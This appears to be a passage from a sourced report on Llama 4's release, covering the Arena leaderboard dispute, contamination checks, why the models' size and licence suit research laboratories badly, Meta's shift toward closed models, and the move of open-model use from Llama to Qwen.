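Arena replied that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that may publish the better of two scores benefits from noise. The two sides disagree about how much. Singh and colleagues ran simulations and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these numbers depended on how far apart the simulated variants were, which the researchers had chosen. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing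 as new votes came in after release. By the formula above, an 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of less than 52%.

Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Arena was defending its own product and eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. Arena said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test models under them. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing so and suspected that only some companies knew they could. Arena agreed that when a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

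Private testing may also help a company in a way that new votes do not correct, because each variant on the site brings in real users' prompts that the company can train on. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about the leaderboard. Arena also thinks it is good if testing helps companies find their best model. Willison thought this missed the most interesting point, which was that companies that can submit dozens of models and hide all but the best have a strong incentive to game the ranking.

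None of this shows how Meta obtained its score of 1417. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they do not know whether Meta picked the best of the 27 variants or how much it gained. The drop from second place to 32nd is too large to be explained by luck of the size Arena estimates. Tuning the model to please Arena's voters could explain it, and Arena's own statement described the experimental Maverick as tuned in this way. Arena replied to the study that it publishes results only for publicly available models, but for about a week its leaderboard showed a result for a version of Maverick that nobody could download.

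### The charge of training on test questions, and independent results

Some people also made a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on questions from the benchmarks it reported. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to hosting companies that had not yet set the models up properly, and he expected the setup to take several days.

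Meta's own figures allow a rough check for contamination. *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, the model's documentation on Hugging Face, gives August 2024 as the cutoff for the pre-training data. LiveCodeBench, one of the tests it reports, used programming problems from October 2024 to February 2025, which that data should not contain. Maverick scored 43.4 on it, compared with 33.3 for Llama 3.3 70B and 27.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, so its improvement in coding was probably real. Scout scored 32.8, slightly below Llama 3.3 70B, although it was five to seven points ahead on MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond, two older tests of knowledge and reasoning. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so would learning more facts without improving at programming. The check relies on Meta's account of its own data and cannot rule out that later stages of training used newer material.

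Llama 4 did better in independent tests than the Arena affair suggested. Artificial Analysis combines seven tests into an index of overall ability. At launch it gave Maverick 49 points, just behind GPT-4o at 50 and DeepSeek's V3 at 53, and gave Scout 36. It then changed its marking to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A", which raised Scout's score to 43 and Maverick's to 50. Part of Scout's low initial score was therefore due to a marking error. But MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond were among the tests whose scores rose, so the index could not settle the question of contamination.

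Maverick was also cheap to run. It used 17 billion active parameters, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek V3. Hosting companies charged a median of $0.24 per million input tokens, as little as a tenth of GPT-4o's price. Unlike V3, Maverick could also handle images. Hugging Face (2025) called the models "a significant leap forward", but it had helped Meta prepare the launch and relied on Meta's own scores.

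Long documents were the clearest weakness. Fiction.live tests whether a model can follow a long story, for example by tracking what each character knows at each point. On texts of 120,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Maverick did no better than Llama 3.3 70B. Meta had advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens, far more than in this test. By its own account, Meta had trained Scout with a context length of 256,000 tokens, in both pre-training and fine-tuning, and relied on the model to generalise to longer texts.

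### Why the models suited laboratories badly

For most safety researchers, Llama 4's size was a greater obstacle than its mediocre scores, since they had long studied models well behind the best. The table compares the two Llama 4 models with the older Llama models closest to them in memory use. The memory figures come from the memory rule, and the test scores come from Meta.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Maverick |
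|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 70 | 109 | 405 | 400 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 70 | 17 | 405 | 17 |
| Weights at 16 bits | 140 GB | 218 GB | 810 GB | 800 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 35 GB | 55 GB | 203 GB | 200 GB |
| MMLU Pro | 68.9 | 74.3 | 73.4 | 80.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.3 | 32.8 | 27.7 | 43.4 |

Maverick suited companies that serve many users, because it scored better than Llama 3.1 405B with a small fraction of the computation per token. But it was hardly easier for a laboratory to run on its own hardware, because its weights take up practically the same memory. Scout needs about 50% more memory than Llama 3.3 70B, which a group with two 80 GB GPUs could already run.

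Meta advertised that Scout fits on a single H100, a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory, but it fits only with the weights rounded to 4 bits. Rounding changes the activations, so a researcher who wants to study the model as Meta trained it needs the full 218 GB of weights. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its software, lists four GPUs for that. Even at 4 bits, the weights leave only about 25 GB of the H100 for intermediate results, far too little for a 10-million-token context.

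The bigger loss was the lack of smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B fits on a 24 GB consumer card at 16 bits, while Scout, the smallest Llama 4 model, does not fit on one even at 4 bits. Meta released no new 8-billion or 70-billion dense model alongside Scout and Maverick, so researchers who had built their work around those sizes had nothing to upgrade to. Groups that make model organisms were even worse off, because fully training Scout would take about 4,400 GB at the planning estimate of 40 GB per billion parameters, against 320 GB for an 8-billion model. Training a small added part while keeping the original weights frozen takes much less memory, but the machine still has to hold all 109 billion parameters.

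The mixture-of-experts design also made the models' internals harder to study. Scout uses experts in every layer, and Maverick in every other layer. If tokens were spread evenly, each of Scout's 16 experts would see about one token in 16, and each of Maverick's 128 experts about one in 128. Training a probe or sparse autoencoder on a single expert would therefore take far more text. Researchers can avoid this by working on the residual stream, which all tokens pass through, but they would still need new tools, since Llama Scope works only with Llama 3.1 8B.

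Meta still published both base and chat versions of Scout and Maverick, a practice safety researchers valued, but it explained less about how it had made them. Hugging Face wrote at launch that it was still waiting for a technical report. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open models are, found no paper on Llama 4 and only code for running it.

For many groups the sensible choice was to stay with Llama 3, but not all of the older files stayed on Meta's download page. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta responds to a question about why Llama 3.1 70B seems to have disappeared from the page by recommending Llama 3.3 70B as a better replacement. It probably is better for someone building a product, but a researcher who needs the exact model from an earlier experiment has to find a copy elsewhere.

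### The licence and users in the European Union

The Llama 4 licence took effect on the day of release and was broadly similar to its predecessors. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse. Anyone who trains another model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must begin the new model's name with "Llama". Users must give Meta their full legal name, date of birth and organisation to download the weights from Hugging Face.

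Meta may end the licence if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. Meta can therefore take away the right to use the weights, even though it cannot recall them. The terms include Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Read literally, this forbids safety experiments that switch off a model's refusals in order to understand them. In its FAQ, Meta invites researchers and academic institutions to write in if the licence prohibits what they want to do, and promises to consider requests case by case.

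The use policy also withholds the basic rights to use, copy, modify and distribute Llama 4's multimodal models from anyone who is "an individual domiciled in, or a company with a principal place of business in" the EU. In the Llama 3.2 generation, the same restriction had applied only to the two larger models, which could read images, while the small text models remained available. Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so the restriction covered everything Meta released at the launch. Meta had given its reason in 2024, when a spokesperson blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", as Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* reported.

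Despite the exclusion, people in the EU may use products that contain Llama 4, and companies based elsewhere may sell such products there. According to Meta's FAQ, someone who lives in Paris and works for an American company may use Scout for that job but not for their own projects. The exclusion does not apply to people in Britain, Switzerland or Norway, which are outside the EU.

Its effect on universities is unclear. A doctoral student in Berlin who downloads Scout on their own account is plainly an individual domiciled in the EU. If the university accepts the licence instead, the licensee is not an individual and may not count as a company either. Meta's FAQ covers employees, subsidiaries and customers of companies, but not this case. A cautious laboratory in the EU could ask Meta for permission or keep to text-only models. Meta's newest text-only model was still Llama 3.3 70B.

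## June 2025 to March 2026: a new laboratory and a new policy on open models

Two months after the poor reception of Llama 4, Meta began to replace the organisation that had built it. In June 2025 it bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that labels training data and evaluates language models, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026), Meta paid $14.3 billion for non-voting shares, and Wang kept his seat on Scale's board. The software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reports a price of $14.8 billion, but the lower figure fits better with the $29 billion valuation in MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*.

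On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which put the company's existing AI groups and a new one under Wang. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, took charge of AI products. Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself and reportedly offered some people at OpenAI and Google as much as $100 million. By August MSL had four parts. Wang directly leads the new group, TBD Lab, which builds the large language models. The other three handle products, computing infrastructure and research.

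On Meta's investor call of 30 July, Zuckerberg said he had become more convinced that small teams do the best frontier research, because each member can keep the whole project in mind (Meta, 2025). Meta's next flagship model would therefore come from a small group whose leader had played no part in the company's decisions to publish Llama. Zuckerberg also told investors that Meta was making good progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, but neither had appeared by January 2026.

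Meta founded its research group, FAIR, in 2013, and Yann LeCun ran it until 2018. FAIR released PyTorch, which researchers use to write much of their machine-learning code, and built the first Llama. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a separate product organisation built every later version, so FAIR's troubles did not in themselves end the Llama line. In October 2025 Meta cut 600 jobs from MSL, which by then included FAIR. LeCun, still the company's chief AI scientist, left on 20 November to start his own firm, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He had been one of the best-known advocates of open models inside Meta, but his departure is weak evidence about the policy on weights, because he and Zuckerberg also seemed to disagree about research strategy. That apparent disagreement had already made some people hesitate when Zuckerberg tried to hire them that summer.

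### What Meta said about open models

Up to March 2026, Meta never announced that it was giving up open flagship models, but its position shifted over several statements. Zuckerberg made the first in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released with Llama 3. The second was his open letter of July 2024, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) compares it with his July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a republished TechCrunch story, includes a spokesperson's statement from the same month. The last row of the table comes from unnamed people in Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025).

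| Date | Speaker | Commitment | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Zuckerberg, interview | "Very inclined" to think open release is good for the community and for Meta; hopes later, larger models will be open too | Has not promised to release everything; will not release a model if a "qualitative change" in its abilities makes that irresponsible; would open a model that cost $10 billion "as long as it's helping us" |
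| July 2024 | Zuckerberg, open letter | Open source is "necessary for a positive AI future"; Meta is working to make it the industry standard | Names no particular future model in the passages Nolan quotes |
| July 2025 | Meta spokesperson | Position "unchanged"; Meta plans to keep releasing leading open models | Meta has not released everything it developed in the past |
| 30 July 2025 | Zuckerberg, second letter | Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible" | Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source" |
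| 30 July 2025 | Zuckerberg, investor call | Expects Meta to keep producing and sharing leading open models | Will not open everything; sharing very large models may mainly help competitors; superintelligence raises new safety concerns |
| December 2025 | Unnamed people, in Bloomberg | None | The next model, codenamed Avocado, may be closed so that Meta can sell access to it |

Meta did not name a model it would publish, or a date, in any of these statements. The interview, the spokesperson's statement and the investor call all included the caveat that Meta does not release everything, so Zuckerberg could tell investors, accurately enough, that Meta's thinking had not "particularly changed". But in April 2024 he had applied the caveat to a hypothetical future model that might be too dangerous to release. By July 2025 he was also applying it to models too large for most people to run, a description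 that already fitted Behemoth.

The spokesperson was responding to a New York Times story about Behemoth. The blogger M.G. Siegler quotes its main claim, that Wang and a few other senior members of the new lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The claim came from two people with knowledge of the matter. BusinessGhana's account of the story adds that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because it did poorly in internal tests, and that testing reportedly stopped when the new lab started work. This supports the claim in Lockwood's undated note that Meta dropped the model for poor performance, although the evidence still comes from unnamed people. Zuckerberg had not yet approved any change of policy.

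Meta also began to talk less about Llama. In 2024 Zuckerberg predicted that Llama would become the "most advanced in the industry". According to Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), a repost of a CNBC story, he gave Llama a whole section of his opening remarks to investors in January 2025 and mentioned it only once in October. Counting mentions is a crude measure, but anyone could have done so before the press reported on Avocado in December.

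Those December reports were more tentative than some of their headlines. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'* notes that CNBC and Bloomberg said only that the model "could" be proprietary. Outsiders could not be sure until April 2026, when Meta released Avocado as Muse Spark, without weights.

### The business case for giving models away

Patel asked Zuckerberg why a company would give away something that had cost billions of dollars. Zuckerberg answered that Meta had long shared its low-level infrastructure, such as designs for servers and data centres, but kept the code of products like Instagram to itself. He treated models as infrastructure. By 2026, some of the premises of this argument no longer held.

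One premise of Meta's open releases was that the company did not make its money by selling access to its models. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", as it would for a company that did. This was still true in the second quarter of 2025, when advertising brought in $46.6 billion of Meta's $47.5 billion in revenue. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors she did not expect generative AI to contribute much revenue in 2025 or 2026. If Bloomberg's sources were right, though, by December Meta wanted to sell access to its next model, and a free copy would compete with the paid one.

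Zuckerberg also assumed that the model was not the product. He told Patel that if "the model ends up being more of the product itself", opening it would be "a trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He saw no sign of this in April 2024. By July 2025, Meta's AI assistant had more than a billion monthly users, and Zuckerberg told investors that engagement rose as the models behind it improved. Meta's stated goal was now "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Features and user data partly distinguish an assistant from its competitors, but much of its quality comes from the model. Of all the premises, this one had weakened most clearly, and it was the one Zuckerberg had identified as a possible reason to stop opening models.

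Another premise was that outsiders would make Meta's models cheaper to run. The precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published its hardware designs. Suppliers standardised on them, prices fell, and by Zuckerberg's account Meta saved billions of dollars. He expected to spend tens of billions on AI, possibly more than a hundred billion, so a 10% gain in efficiency would again save billions. This argument grew stronger as Meta's capital expenditure rose from $72 billion in 2025 to a planned $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. But outsiders improve the models they use, and Llama 4 had given them less reason to use Meta's. Meta could also benefit from other companies' models without publishing its own. Bloomberg reported that the Avocado team was using several outside models in training, including one from Google, according to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching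 open Llama models for Avocado*.

Zuckerberg also argued that releasing a model would give rivals little, since other competitive models were available anyway. A year later he told investors that sharing very large models might be "primarily helping competitors". His plans for Meta might explain the change. He told the same investors that the new lab was working on models that would "push the frontier in the next year or so", and a company that expects to be ahead has more to lose by publishing its models. Meta's competitive position at the time does not explain the change, because Llama 4 had left the company further behind than it had been in mid-2024.

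Zuckerberg also defended open models as protection against gatekeepers. Apple and Google control the mobile platforms and had sometimes refused to let Meta launch features, and he feared that a few companies with the best closed models would gain the same power over AI. He was still making this argument in spring 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, where he added that a company selling access through an API can change it after its customers have come to rely on it. That is a fair description of supplier risk, and the argument still held in 2026. But Meta could protect itself by building a good model of its own, without publishing it. Publishing the model protected other developers from gatekeepers and helped Meta only indirectly, by encouraging them to build tools around Llama.

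### Safety concerns and commercial motives

Meta gave safety as its reason for caution. The timing lends this some support, because Zuckerberg had raised the possibility of closing a model on safety grounds in April 2024, well before anyone reported that Meta wanted to sell one. The risk is also real. When Patel pressed him about users who fine-tune away a model's safeguards, Zuckerberg conceded that some people would try.

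But there is little sign that a safety finding led Meta to close Avocado. On the investor call, Zuckerberg tied the new concerns to "real superintelligence", and he had defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Avocado was far from that. According to The Next Web, Meta delayed it in early 2026 because it fell short of rivals' models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Safety could still have been a motive, because a model weaker than the best closed systems can be more dangerous than anything people can already download. However, Zuckerberg did not name a capability that would lead Meta to withhold a model, either in his second letter or in his answer to investors. When Patel said in 2024 that he wished Meta would write such thresholds down in advance, Zuckerberg called it a fair point, then said that Meta was concentrating on more ordinary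 harms such as violence and fraud.

Zuckerberg had also argued in 2024 that openness was a safety measure. He told Patel that wide access to AI worried him less than an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger AI than everyone else. In his 2025 letter, he still wrote that a free society requires empowering people as much as possible, but he did not explain why the balance of risks had shifted towards keeping some models closed.

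The commercial explanation has better evidence, though less than the number of articles about it suggests. The strongest evidence is Zuckerberg's on-the-record remark about helping competitors, which he made before he mentioned safety. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Meta might close Avocado to charge for it. The Decoder reports that support for openness inside Meta faded after Llama 4, and Engadget reports that Wang apparently favoured closed models. Both were summarising other outlets' reporting, so neither is independent confirmation.

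Other accounts are journalists' interpretations. Nolan notes that rivals can copy or adapt an open model and so erode its maker's lead. The Next Web thinks this risk mattered more to Meta than its stated hope of opening later versions. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that the earlier policy had given Meta influence over developers but that its rivals had earned more by selling access. Shortly before Muse Spark's release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to open versions of its new models but keep some of the largest ones proprietary. Axios saw this as a hedge that would attract developers while protecting a competitive edge.

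Either motive would lead Meta to keep its largest models closed and publish smaller ones, since the largest are the most valuable and probably the most dangerous. Commercial motives were probably the main cause, because discussions about a closed model began within weeks of the new lab's founding, after a disappointing release and a $14.3 billion investment, and nobody has reported that a dangerous capability prompted those discussions. Safety may have been a sincere secondary concern that would matter more with stronger models, but the published evidence can't show how much weight Meta gave it.

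### Whether a reader in 2024 could have foreseen the change

In the April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg had already described conditions under which Meta might stop publishing its best models. He said that releasing them had to be responsible and had to help Meta, and that the calculation would change if the model became the product. He also said that investors found open release so hard to understand that they took it for a temporary phase before Meta made its models proprietary, though he thought they were wrong.

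Doubters also saw Meta's openness as a tactic. *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), an AFP article published by The Star in July, reports their argument that Meta had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to disrupt the companies ahead of it. Meta turned towards a closed model when it had just fallen further behind, whereas this theory implied that it would do so once it caught up. The doubters overlooked that giving a model away disrupts rivals only if the model is good enough for people to want it, and Llama 4 was no longer clearly the best free model.

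The July 2024 letter gave the opposite impression, and more people probably read it than heard the relevant parts of a long interview. Its claim that open source was necessary for a good future with AI sounded like a lasting principle, and Meta backed it up the same week by releasing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time. Even in the interview, Zuckerberg said he was optimistic that Meta could keep opening its models "for the foreseeable future". Anyone who considered both had reason to expect at least one more open generation, which came with Llama 4.

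The timing was much harder to predict. In 2024 nobody outside Meta could have known that its next generation of models would disappoint and that Meta would respond by bringing in new leadership, all within a year of the letter. The debate about whether Meta would stay open also didn't draw attention to the size of its models, which were already too large for many laboratories to use before Meta's new laboratory existed.

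## 2024 to 2026: how model use moved from Llama to Qwen

By the time Meta released its first closed flagship model in April 2026, most new work on open models had already moved from Llama, mainly to Alibaba's Qwen. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) documents the move in the most detail. Nathan Lambert first gathered the data to argue for stronger American open models, which gives him a reason to stress how far American developers have fallen behind, but most of the data is public and others can check it.

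### How the ATOM Report counts use

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and small models that only sort or index text, which can dominate the totals. They compare the models by downloads, derivatives, and the amount of text that hosted models process.

Hugging Face counts any request to the servers that hold a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches the same model every night therefore adds far more to the count than a university group that saves one copy and works on it for a year. This makes downloads a loose measure of use. For example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B had 20.6 million downloads by 23 May 2026. At 810 GB each, that many complete copies would total about 17 billion gigabytes, so most of the requests must have been for less than the whole model.

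Lambert and Brand also changed their method in July 2025. For the period up to 10 July, they used historical data from Hugging Face and removed abnormal spikes. Since then, they have recorded the totals daily with their own program and left the spikes in, so some of the later growth may come from the change in method. They also give two different totals for all tracked models up to March 2026, 2.04 billion and "over 3 billion". The smaller one matches the sum of their regional figures.

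The derivative count relies on a tag that uploaders add to name the model they started from. It includes derivatives with more than five downloads, except those that are just copies repackaged for personal computers. Each family's share is its percentage of the derivatives uploaded in a given month. This share reflects change much faster than a running total, but it gives a hobbyist's weekend project the same weight as a research group's model organism. It also misses derivatives that people don't upload.

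The last measure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hosted models from many companies. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most used open models in each month, so a model family that drops out of the top ten counts as zero even if people still use it. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter for *Economies of Open Intelligence*, their own study of open models, because they found its range of models and users too narrow and its figures skewed towards models with no API elsewhere. That skew probably understates Llama's use, since many hosting companies offered it.

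### Llama's decline on each measure

| Measure | Llama's peak | Llama later | Leader later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new derivatives | 44%, August 2024 | 11%, February 2026 | Qwen, 69%, February 2026 |
| Share of OpenRouter tokens | 37.4%, January 2025 | Zero, August 2025 | DeepSeek, 31.1%, January 2026 |
| Cumulative downloads | Still growing | 476.0 million, March 2026 | Qwen, 942.1 million, March 2026 |

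In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen passed Llama in cumulative downloads during August 2025. By 1 September, Qwen had 325.4 million downloads and Llama had 323.7 million. That margin of about half of one per cent is well within the noise of the data, so the exact month means little. Over the next six months, Qwen added 617 million downloads and Llama added 152 million, a gap too wide to be noise.

Later counts agree on the shift to Qwen but differ widely on its size. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, reported Hugging Face figures for 2026 up to mid-August of about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta (*Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model*, 2026). The Qwen figure is more than twice the all-time total that Lambert and Brand had counted five months earlier, probably because Hugging Face included many Qwen models that they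 leave out. Alibaba's own figure was 3 billion. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) describes this as the total for the past six months, while CCPIT describes it as the cumulative total across all platforms.

Counts of derivatives also vary by source, so comparisons should stay within one source. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the name. In August, Alibaba claimed 300,000, while Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448, which was 4.7 times the number for Llama.

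Qwen's lead also disappears on OpenRouter, where the most used model in June 2026 was DeepSeek's V4 Flash, followed by models from Xiaomi, Tencent, MiniMax and Meituan, with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 sixth. Neither Qwen nor Llama was in the top six. The ranking comes from a Mozilla report, which @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026) summarises. Llama lost users who download and adapt models to Qwen, and it lost users who rent large models by the token first to DeepSeek and then to several other Chinese companies.

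### What explains the decline

If Meta's retreat from open models drove users away, Llama's share should have held up until the retreat began. We can test this by comparing the date of the retreat with the date Llama's share began to fall.

| Date | Releases and decisions | Where Llama stood |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 is a month old | 44% of new derivatives, its peak |
| September 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen 2.5; Meta releases Llama 3.2 | Qwen begins to take derivative share from Llama and Mistral |
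| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3; Llama 3.3 | The best Chinese open model overtakes the best American one on Arena |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 37.4% of OpenRouter tokens, its peak |
| April 2025 | Llama 4; Qwen 3 | |
| May 2025 | | About 10% of new derivatives, where it then stays |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg says Meta will not open everything | |
| August 2025 | | Out of OpenRouter's top ten |
| April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark without weights | |

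Llama's share of new derivatives had already dropped from 44% to roughly 10% by May 2025, a month after Llama 4 and two months before Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would keep some models closed. Nearly all of the fall happened while Meta was still publishing its best models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports similar timing in a separate Stanford analysis, where models built on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's dominate the monthly chart of new fine-tuned models from January 2025.

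Lambert and Brand treat Qwen 2.5 as the turning point. One reason is its range of sizes. Their lists of the most downloaded models include seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Meta's text-only Llama 3 models had nothing between 8 and 70 billion, while Qwen 2.5 had models of 14 and 32 billion. By the memory rule, the 32-billion model takes 16 GB at 4 bits, so someone with a 24 GB consumer card could run a model four times the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

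Quality mattered too. Lambert's Interconnects post *8 plots that explain the state of open models* gives it as the main reason for choosing Chinese models and treats licences, sizes and documentation as secondary. He argues that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in use because people tend to choose the best open model available. This fits Llama's position on OpenRouter, where customers can switch models by changing the name in a request, but it fits the data on derivatives less well. DeepSeek had a stronger flagship than Qwen, but in February 2026 Qwen alone accounted for 69% of new derivatives, out of 70% for all Chinese developers. People who fine-tune models seem to have preferred a good model of a manageable size to the best open model.

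DeepSeek's effect is clearest in hosted use, where its V3 and R1 models accounted for up to 75.6% of the OpenRouter tokens in June 2025. Lambert and Brand link Llama's collapse on OpenRouter to the release of Llama 4, but Llama peaked there in January, the month DeepSeek released R1. The decline they report runs from January to August and spans both releases, so it can't show how much each contributed. A better Llama 4 might have won back some of the users Llama lost.

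Google kept publishing open models while Meta faltered, releasing Gemma 2 in July 2024 and Gemma 3 in March 2025 in sizes that suit small laboratories. Yet Gemma's use stagnated while Qwen's grew, and Gemma's share of new derivatives settled at about 10%, the same as Llama's. Meta might therefore have done no better than Google even if it had kept releasing small dense models. The comparison is imperfect because Llama started from a much stronger position and had more users to keep.

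Meta's retreat probably does more to explain why Llama never recovered than why it first lost the lead. Interest in a new open model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, and developers who stop releasing models tend to lose share quickly. Meta released no new Llama model in the rest of 2025, so it had nothing to regain attention with. The lead had also changed before without any supplier closing its models. Mistral had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, eight months before Llama's peak, and lost the lead while it was still releasing models.

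### Why people still download Llama

Llama was downloaded 152 million times after Qwen overtook it, or about 25 million times a month, even though its newest model dated from April 2025. Interconnects found at the end of 2025 that Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western model family, although Meta no longer updated or supported it.

Most of these downloads seem to be of models from 2024. In Lambert and Brand's lists for May 2026, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is the most downloaded model of its size, with 152.4 million lifetime downloads, ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B with 133.8 million. Llama 3.1 70B is also the most downloaded model of its size. Neither Scout nor Maverick is in the top ten for its size, which would have taken 3.5 million downloads for Scout and 3.8 million for Maverick.

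It is hard to tell from download counts how many people use a model. Longpre and colleagues, who had access to Hugging Face's internal logs, found that outdated software downloads old models without using them. For example, the vLLM software automatically downloads OPT-125M, a small model Meta released in 2022, whenever its developers test a change. To filter out such downloads, they count each user at most once a day per model, and for many of their results they ignore downloads of models more than a year old.

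Applying that second rule to Llama would remove nearly everything. Llama 3.1 turned a year old in July 2025, just before Qwen took the lead, and Llama 3.3 did in December. The rule makes sense for finding out which models developers are choosing now, but it discards much of the evidence for a study of dependence, because a scientist who reruns an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B two years later is still a real user of the model. The true number of Llama users lies somewhere between the two counts, and the published data can't place it more precisely.

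### Whether dependence fell or changed supplier

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

With shares written as fractions, the index is 1 if one supplier has everything and close to 0 if very many suppliers have a little each. It is also the chance that two new derivatives picked at random start from the same family of models. The square of the leader's share is the chance that both start from the leader's family.

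The leading family's squared share was 0.32 (0.57²) at Mistral's peak in December 2023, 0.19 (0.44²) at Llama's peak in August 2024, and 0.48 (0.69²) for Qwen in February 2026. By this measure, Llama was the least dominant of the three families that have led the field, and the shift from Llama to Qwen made new work on open models about two and a half times as concentrated on one supplier.

These squares count only the leading family, but the full index also rose. In August 2024 it was at most about 0.40, because the other families shared 56% of new derivatives and none had more than Llama's 44%. In February 2026 Qwen and Llama alone contributed 0.49.

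The choice of month matters more. Alibaba released the Qwen 3.5 series in February 2026, and a big launch may have pushed Qwen's share above its usual level. Its share of downloads among the nine largest developers rose from 59% in December 2025 to 68% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen as having a base of 40% or more between May 2025 and March 2026. The square of a 40% share is 0.16, below the square of Llama's peak share. The evidence for higher concentration is good for early 2026 but weaker for most of 2025.

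The result also depends on the size of model people need. Qwen has 44% of all downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which include most of the models a single consumer graphics card can run at full precision. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, with 47%. The squares of these shares are 0.19 and 0.22, so no supplier is as dominant in either size class as Qwen looks in the monthly derivative figures. A group that works on small models is most likely to rely on Alibaba, and one that studies the largest open models is most likely to rely on DeepSeek.

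In Longpre and colleagues' count for the whole of Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen account had 4.6% of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Their data include image generators and speech models, and this ranking credits the account that uploaded the files, even if it only repackaged someone else's model. The account with the largest share, 16.4%, was a community that repackages models in this way. The count is useful for studying Hugging Face as a platform, but it is a poor measure of whose language models people rely on.

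None of these figures measures how hard it would be to switch models. Someone who has fine-tuned a Qwen model on their own data can often run the same script on Gemma within a day, while someone who has trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders on one model has to start again, but the figures count both equally. Llama's share fell from 44% to about 10% in nine months, which suggests that people who make derivatives could leave a supplier easily, and they could presumably leave Alibaba as easily if it gave them a reason. The more easily they can switch, the less a high share indicates how much damage a supplier could do.

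Concentration on Qwen leaves researchers with fewer independent choices if Qwen's developer changes its policy. The newer American suppliers are much smaller. Lambert and Brand count 30.7 million downloads of Nvidia's Nemotron models between August 2025 and late March 2026, 14.8 million of the Allen Institute for AI's models and 8.6 million of IBM's. All the smaller American entrants together had about 56 million in that period, while Qwen had 942 million over its lifetime. Researchers who can't use Chinese models because of employer or government restrictions have even fewer choices.

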